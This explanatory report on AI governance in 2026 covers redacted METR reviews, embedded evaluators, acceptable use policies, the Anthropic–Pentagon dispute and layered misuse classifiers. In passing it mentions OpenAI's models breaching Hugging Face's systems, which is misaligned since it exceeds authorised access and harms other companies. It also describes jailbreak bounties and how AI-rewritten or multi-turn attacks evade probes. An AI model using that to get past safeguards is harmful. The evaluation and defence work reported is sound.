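METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of its research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden material, but could not show that material to readers. Brinsa reports that METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

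Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

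The second reason, safety, is a serious one. If the danger is that AI research is accelerating faster than people can make it safe, publishing a list of the techniques responsible could increase that danger. Publishing a classifier's weak points, or details of a biological test that would help someone build a weapon, could also do harm. But the commercial reason justifies hiding the same pages, so a reader cannot tell which reason decided a given redaction. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when it made these redactions.

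One partial remedy is to let an outsider read everything and report whether the redactions matter. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version, and METR assessed both the argument and the redactions planned for the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. That is much more reassuring than METR's November statement that most of its best evidence was missing.

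Officials could go further than an invited reviewer. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report. That would keep the techniques from competitors while giving someone other than Anthropic a say in what the public needs to know.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to more permanent arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

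OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are clearly better than those of some earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But readers knew that only because METR said so, and they might never have heard of the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

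| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
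| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
| Four groups embedded at OpenAI | Material within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a broad view. OpenAI's involves more organisations, so it depends less on any single group's methods, but an agreed scope may keep an evaluator from following a problem into another part of the company. The right to ask for a delay also matters, because a finding that arrives two months after launch can correct the record only after customers have chosen the model and built products on it.

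Anthropic's claim to "narrow" redactions will not be tested until the embedded staff report something the company would prefer to keep private. The heavy redactions in November are not a fair test, because McCandlish said that work began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. The evaluators' independence is also limited in practice. METR takes no payment for its assessments, NDTV reports, but it accepts model access and usage credits from the companies it evaluates. It also depends on those companies for continued access.

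### A report writer's objection

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches and helped draft the company's safety framework. He resigned around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years, and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he concedes that OpenAI has thrived this way. But he argues that improving safeguards after they fail guarantees that some will fail, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples is the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models.

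The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems. That science would need to let researchers show that a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

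OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

Iterative deployment is reasonable in some cases because real users do things that testers never think of, and a staged release can reveal a fault while the company can still limit the damage. This argument is strong for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a few early users, because the company can find and correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks into another company's systems, and it does not hold for irreversible harm.

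In the quoted passages, the former employee attacks OpenAI's pace and culture but does not allege that its safety reports were false. This is one person's account, but few people were better placed to judge how much care went into the work behind the reports, and he thought it was not enough. OpenAI's assurance that it holds models back is hard to check against its system cards, because it writes them for the models it has decided to release.

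## Acceptable use policies: what they forbid and whom they bind

An acceptable use policy is part of a contract, whereas a user who ignores a list of discouraged uses in a model card breaks no agreement. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, draws this distinction before comparing the policies of 30 developers. How much the contract matters depends on who agreed to it and whether the developer can detect violations.

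### How a policy binds

People who use a hosted model accept the policy by using the service. For example, under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), each individual user who accesses the service agrees to a contract that includes the acceptable use policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users it suspects of a breach, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or end it. Anthropic doesn't need a court for any of this because it controls the service.

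The same policy covers companies that build on Claude, customers who reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of other firms' products. A student using a homework app built on Claude is therefore supposed to follow Anthropic's rules, perhaps without knowing Anthropic is involved. In practice, Anthropic depends on the app's maker, which must tell students they are talking to an AI, meet extra requirements for products used by minors, and make sure any agents it builds comply with the policy. If the maker lets students break the rules, Anthropic can restrict its access, but that would also affect the students who followed them.

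Cloud providers complicate this further because they have usage policies of their own. When Klyman wrote, Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the others on fewer than 60% of the restrictions he tracked. A cloud provider could enforce each developer's policy separately, but Klyman found little evidence that providers had built the systems to do so. Applying the strictest version of every rule to all the models would prohibit some uses that a model's developer allows.

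For open-weight models, the restrictions are usually in the licence. Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, users promised not to use the model for listed purposes or let others do so. They also agreed to cover Meta against claims arising from their use. In principle, Meta could sue someone who broke these terms. But such licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Klyman also cites an argument that the restrictions fail once the model is passed on, because the first recipient has no duty to enforce them against the next and the developer cannot sue the next recipient either. The developer would also have to discover the breach first, without server logs.

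These licences still influence companies whose lawyers worry about breaking them and people who had no harmful plans, but they do very little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy of the model. Some developers attach no use restrictions, as xAI did when it released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### What 30 developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman collected the acceptable use policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of the developers had released the weights of their main model. He read each policy line by line and counted a restriction under an existing category only where the wording was nearly identical, which produced 127 distinct restrictions.

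Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 items. Cohere and OpenAI had 46 each, Meta and Stability AI had 44 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi developer of the Falcon models, had six. The most common subjects were misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only nine developers explicitly restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice, seven restricted weapons, and seven restricted surveillance.

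Klyman suggests that misinformation ranks above child sexual abuse material because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The count is weak evidence for this, because all 30 policies ban illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material even when a policy doesn't mention it. Most misinformation is legal, so developers that want to ban it have to name it. A policy that lists more prohibited uses is therefore not necessarily stricter.

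Developers of open models listed an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman suggests this is because many open developers reuse standard licences with long lists, and because the average excludes those with no policy. He also points out that a prohibition may be less of a burden for a developer that has no means of enforcing it.

Many restrictions protected the developer's business. Six developers banned training other models on their model's outputs, and another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service. Other restrictions reflected local law. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek used wording drawn from official guidance to prohibit content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state.

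Some bans were broad enough to prohibit useful work. Meta banned uses of Llama 2 that risked bodily harm, including the operation of heavy machinery, but did not define "heavy machinery". A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken the licence. Klyman also worries about drug charities, because bans on content about illegal drugs make no exception for safety advice for people who use them.

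Developers said much less about enforcement. Klyman's earlier blog post of the same title, which uses data from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. In the later data he used for the full study, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal and seven said whether they explained their decisions. That is an improvement, although the two groups of companies differ and disclosing "some" information is an easy standard to meet. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Someone had very likely broken the rules, so Google was either relying on other terms or not enforcing this policy.

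### Weapons, hacking, surveillance and sexual content

Anthropic's current policy is much more detailed than most of those in the 2024 study. OpenAI, Google and Meta have had more than two years to revise theirs since then, so their 2024 policies can serve as a baseline for comparison but not as a guide to what customers are allowed to do today.

| Subject | Anthropic, current policy | OpenAI, Google and Meta, April 2024 |
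|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, including targeting software and armed drones | OpenAI and Meta had explicit bans; Google did not |
| Cyber operations | Bans malware, and bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission | Bans on malware were common across the 30 developers |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, predictive policing and battlefield management | OpenAI and Google banned some kinds, in Google's case tracking or monitoring people without consent |
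| Sexual content | Bans depictions of sex acts and erotic chat | Meta banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence |

In 2024 Google had no explicit weapons ban, but it banned illegal uses, as the other developers did, so the practical difference concerned lawful arms manufacturers. Anthropic says its policy does not exclude any industry as such, so a missile company could use Claude to write a job advert but not to design a missile. OpenAI moved towards military customers in January 2024, when it reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but it still had an explicit weapons ban that April.

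Anthropic's surveillance rule covers a lot of ordinary police work. It prohibits using Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, but allows legal research by police and courts. It also permits monitoring that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on their bank accounts.

The differences over sexual content have the most to do with taste. Klyman notes that sex workers could use chatbots to answer clients, which might reduce the harassment they face. A blanket ban like Anthropic's lets the company refuse that use without deciding whether it is harmful.

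Anthropic may also agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it thinks the contract and safeguards reduce the risk enough. Klyman had warned about such private contracts because the public and regulators see only the published policy and may misjudge how a company's models are being used.

### How a cyber rule separates a tester from an attacker

Anthropic's policy bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to attack its patient portal and report the weaknesses. The tester asks Claude to find a flaw in the login page and write code to exploit it. This request follows the policy because the hospital authorised the work, but a thief who wanted the patient records would break the policy by sending exactly the same request.

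Anthropic allows security research, testing and tool development in any of these circumstances, provided the work is legal:

- the user owns or operates the system
- the system's owner has authorised the work
- the work falls within an authorised bug bounty programme or a vulnerability disclosure policy.

These exceptions apply to the whole section on computer systems. They therefore seem to cover malware and denial-of-service tools (which overwhelm a system with traffic) built for an authorised test, even though the bans on those tools don't mention permission.

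The permission extends only as far as the owner's authority. If the hospital's portal sends payments to a billing company's server, the hospital's agreement does not allow the tester to attack that server. A researcher with no connection to the hospital can still install the same portal software on their own computer and look for flaws there. None of these permissions allow anyone to jailbreak Claude itself, which requires Anthropic's prior authorisation under a separate rule.

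The policy doesn't say what proof of permission a user needs, such as a signed contract, a letter from the owner or evidence of who controls a website. A thief who lies about having permission might get help from the model but would still be violating the policy. The safeguards can also block testers who are following the rules, and Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Testers who want fewer blocked requests can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has its own eligibility criteria.

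The rule therefore does little to distinguish the thief from the tester while they are typing. It is mainly useful later, when it gives Anthropic grounds to ban the thief and gives the tester a defence if the company asks questions. A sensible tester would keep a copy of the hospital's written agreement.

### How developers revise their policies

Developers can loosen their policies as well as tighten them. In July 2024, Meta changed its licence to let people use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other models. Klyman thinks Meta may have done this to gain market share. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) broadly banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* relaxed that ban in August 2025, and the current rules focus on deception, such as fake supporters and false information about voting. They allow a volunteer to ask Claude for an honest leaflet supporting a candidate,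 which the 2024 policy prohibited.

Anthropic announced the latest revision of its acceptable use policy in October 2026, about five weeks before it took effect on 12 November. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that the company combined its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section covering both political and commercial activity. It also clarified its requirements for sensitive uses in areas such as health and finance, and added controls for when Claude operates physical equipment. A qualified person must now be able to watch a robot that could injure someone and stop it at any time.

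The same revision added a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is unusual because most of the policy protects people, institutions or Anthropic's business rather than the models. Anthropic says it applies only in extreme cases, when a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and that ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and has described letting them leave distressing conversations as a precaution with little downside in case they do.

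Enforcement also differs for this rule. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the main mechanism is Claude's ability to end a conversation on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic first gave that ability to two models in August 2025. The model will therefore usually be the first to judge whether someone has broken the rule, without a public definition of cruelty. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company did not immediately respond when asked for one.

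Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had already objected to the thinking behind such measures. He argues that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to believe it may be conscious and entitled to rights, which would make a more capable system harder to control. This is a stronger argument against how Anthropic trains its models than against a rule for users. A company could ban pointless cruelty without teaching the model anything about its own rights, though it would then need another way to enforce the ban.

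### The dispute with the US defence department

The two restrictions that have caused Anthropic the most trouble were in its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, not in its public policy. The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

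Those two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model deployed on the department's systems.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In March, the department formally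 designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's case is mainly about who commands the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to reject a system that required such a call.

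Michael was still making this argument on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and pointed out that the department's suppliers are weapons developers. Anthropic's public policy does forbid both, but the department had its own, looser terms. His complaint is stronger for a contractor on the public terms, because the policy mentions tailored restrictions only for government customers.

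Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's accusation that the company wanted a veto over operations. But the department gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, so being free to switch suppliers would have been little help to a commander in the middle of a war.

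The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the law in her case, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose these penalties. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

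On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, in a case involving a differently worded law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, explains that the majority did not require the government to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it. The majority also concluded that the designation was a response to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology.

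On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December.

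While the ruling stands, some government contractors may have to report where they use Claude in federal work and stop using it if the department tells them to. A developer that insists on a restriction may therefore lose business from companies that did not object to it.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to decide how the military operates. Two years earlier, Klyman had made a broader version of the same objection, arguing that developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners, and largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. A big corporate customer can negotiate, but an individual has to accept the terms or leave. When a few companies supply most of the leading models, a ban they all adopt works much like a regulation, except that no legislature voted on it and voters can't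 remove the people who wrote it.

One reply is that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it dislikes, and the customer can go elsewhere. This is a good answer to the defence department, which could negotiate its own terms and, in Hegseth's words, had "many other vendors to choose from". It is weaker for an individual who finds the same ban at every large developer. That person could turn to an open-weight model with no use restrictions, if a good enough one exists and they can run it.

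Amodei's argument from expertise also supports some rules better than others. A developer probably knows more than its customers about how often a model makes mistakes, which is a good reason to listen when it says the model should not choose human targets. But that knowledge does not give the developer any special authority over whether adults should be able to write erotica with the model.

Developers could consult the public. Klyman describes an experiment in which researchers surveyed Americans about how language models should behave and used the answers to train an Anthropic model. He considers such efforts too limited to make the companies' power legitimate. The survey also did not shape the contract that users have to accept.

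The department prefers to allow any lawful use, which leaves the limits to elected lawmakers, but lawmakers have mostly not set any. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable use policies to officials and to companies that build on their models, but does not require them to ban specific uses or enforce their policies. China's official guidance does specify what developers must prohibit, in a list of 31 risks. The list includes subverting state power, which shows that government rules can restrict people much more than a company's rules do.

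For the two uses in dispute, though, legislation would be better than either side's contract. A federal law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would apply to the department whichever company supplied the model. Without one, the department can avoid Anthropic's limits by buying from a competitor that doesn't ask for them.

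## Detecting misuse and limiting access

A developer can enforce its usage policy only against misuse it notices, and human reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of what users send to a popular hosted model. Developers therefore rely on automated checks, which start when someone opens an account and can continue for weeks after the model has answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says its members typically use several layers of protection because every method has known weaknesses.

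### The checks a request passes through

A developer can start by checking accounts, asking for proof of identity and watching for logins from unexpected places or odd patterns of API calls. The Forum suggests strong identity checks for anyone who gets relaxed safeguards, partly to stop one person from opening many accounts. Account checks help establish who is making a request, but not whether the request is dangerous, and they can fail when someone else is using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that companies copying a model through distillation (training another model on its outputs) often use thousands of fake accounts.

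An input classifier then examines the prompt. The simplest kind is a general language model prompted to classify text as harmful or not. It is easy to set up, but running a second language model on every request adds cost and delay. A smaller model trained for the job is cheaper to run but takes longer to build. For its classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and restricted content, and uses it to generate training examples.

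A probe requires even less computation because it uses activations, the long lists of numbers a language model already produces as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the text is harmful, which adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on an open Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model.

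All these input classifiers classify the text, so they can miss a harmful purpose behind an ordinary question or block a harmless question that resembles an attack.

If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse. Developers train it on examples of requests to decline and reward it for answers that follow their rules. The model can take the whole conversation into account and help with the safe part of a request. But this training changes the model's behaviour without removing its abilities, so refusals are not reliable. Too much of this training also makes a model decline legitimate medical questions.

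An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop the model partway through. This catches some cases where a harmless-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer. But a classifier that reads only the answer can misjudge it, because the same sentence can mean different things after different questions. Anthropic's researchers therefore developed an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt.

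Images can also be checked by hash matching. Software turns an image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. A match is strong evidence because people have already identified the original image as illegal. The method cannot find images that nobody has catalogued, such as newly photographed or generated ones. Those require a classifier or a human reviewer, and both make more mistakes.

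The last check is for patterns across conversations and accounts. Someone running an extortion campaign might send hundreds of requests that each look like routine programming. Automated systems can compare stored requests, link related accounts and flag the combination. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage as another example of misuse visible only across many requests. This analysis cannot cover data the developer has deleted or activity on another company's model. It may also come too late to prevent the first harmful answers.

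### What a developer does with a flag

The developer can block the answer, end the session, slow the account with a rate limit, or send the case to a human reviewer. A rate limit gives the developer time to investigate without cutting off a customer who may have done nothing wrong. The Forum recommends matching the response to the severity of the threat.

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic often sends it to a weaker model. For Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. If the classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, companies using the API have to configure this fallback themselves. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company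 promised to tell users each time.

Anthropic did not apply that principle to everything. It also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a restriction may make it harder for attackers to study, but it also gives an honest researcher who receives a poor answer no reason to look elsewhere.

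The developer has to decide how suspicious a request must be before it triggers any of these responses. A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer acts on scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but produces more false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team set a threshold for detecting cyberattacks. The team picked the threshold that minimized a weighted average of the error rates on different kinds of traffic. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The team weighted errors on ordinary traffic so heavily because real attacks are very rare.

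Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, because it judged that a single missed case could be catastrophic. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

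A developer can reduce a classifier's interventions by making it more accurate, but also by raising its threshold or allowing more uses. Anthropic says its August classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful biology, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session then fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic had begun to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about another 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

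Customers had pressed for these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Such pressure gives a company a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, which makes published miss rates more important.

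### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

When misuse is very rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 out of 1 billion conversations with a model involve real planning of serious harm. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 950 dangerous conversations but also flags about 1 million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

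Suppose the developer runs a second, more accurate classifier on the flagged conversations. It keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones. About 10,855 conversations remain flagged, of which 855, or 8%, are dangerous.

| Illustrative example | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Human review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
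| After the first classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 83,000 hours |
| After both classifiers | 855 | About 10,000 | 8% | About 900 hours |

The second classifier cuts the reading from an impossible amount to about five months of full-time work for one person, but it misses 95 dangerous conversations in addition to the 50 that the first classifier missed.

The false-alarm rate matters far more to the reviewers than the catch rate. Raising the first classifier's catch rate from 95% to 99% would find 40 more dangerous conversations, while halving its false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 500,000 fewer harmless ones.

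The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If both are triggered by the same alarming words, the second will keep many more than 1% of the false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. These results are a good reason to pair different kinds of classifier, although two that share training data are unlikely to be fully independent.

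Even after both stages, about eleven in twelve flagged conversations are harmless. A developer might accept that rate if the only consequence is an answer from a weaker model, but it would be far too high to justify automatic bans or reports to the police.

### What the measurements show

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's early system on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in that sample. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a large overhead on every request to stop very few of them.

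Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation required by arranging classifiers in stages. A probe monitors every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier 0.45. For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran a "shadow" test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what the system would have done. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers had, which is much less than 3.5% of the computation needed to run the model.

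The paper's comparison of its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025 exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. The team's own version of the previous system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like gain was much smaller. The reduction in computing is more impressive than the drop in refusals.

To measure resistance to attack, the team paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, participants found one serious failure in the final system and no method that worked on all eight. Testing of the previous generation had found 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts. The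 new system seems stronger, but a rate based on one failure is very imprecise. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had also defeated an intermediate version on every question, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Misuse is harder to detect in cybersecurity because attack and defence look so similar. Kramár and colleagues tested probes and language models on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

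| Type of prompt | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
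| Attacks rewritten by an AI to avoid detection | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These rates are much worse than those in the illustrative example. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce 7 million false flags in a billion ordinary requests, and a security professional would face far more interruptions than anyone else. But the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language model. The best results came from using both, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

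Figures from live products tend to be narrower. In July 2026, Anthropic said a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Blocking it mattered because it had prompted US export controls, but the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops attacks the company has not seen. Before the June launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across most requests in a field. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

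None of these studies measures how many real criminals the classifiers catch. Researchers can count the attacks a classifier misses in a test set because they wrote or labelled the prompts, but nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it misses in live traffic. A classifier also can't catch anything when it isn't running, as during Anthropic's eleven-month gap in coverage.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

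A trusted access programme lets vetted users do work that the developer blocks for everyone else. Vetting gives the developer evidence about the person making a request, which a classifier cannot get from the text alone.

The main current example of limiting access is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to paying subscribers and API customers, and its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. If a hospital's penetration tester asks Fable for a working exploit, the request should go to Opus 4.8. If the tester has approval for Mythos, they can ask Mythos instead, which is stronger than Opus 4.8.

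Access to Mythos does not automatically remove every restriction. Alongside the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. When introducing the life sciences programme, Anthropic said participants would get safeguards designed for professional research while all its other safeguards stayed in place. A biologist approved to design proteins therefore does not automatically get help with exploits. The cyber programme also covers some Opus and Sonnet models, which may be enough for a security team that does not need Mythos.

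Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply, with a separate application for each programme. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer might check the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, their intended work, and how much the safeguards need to change to allow it. The developer might also require good security practices, so that a thief cannot reach the less restricted model through an approved user. Initial vetting cannot detect an employee who later decides to misuse the model or loses a password, so the Forum also suggests monitoring these accounts for misuse.

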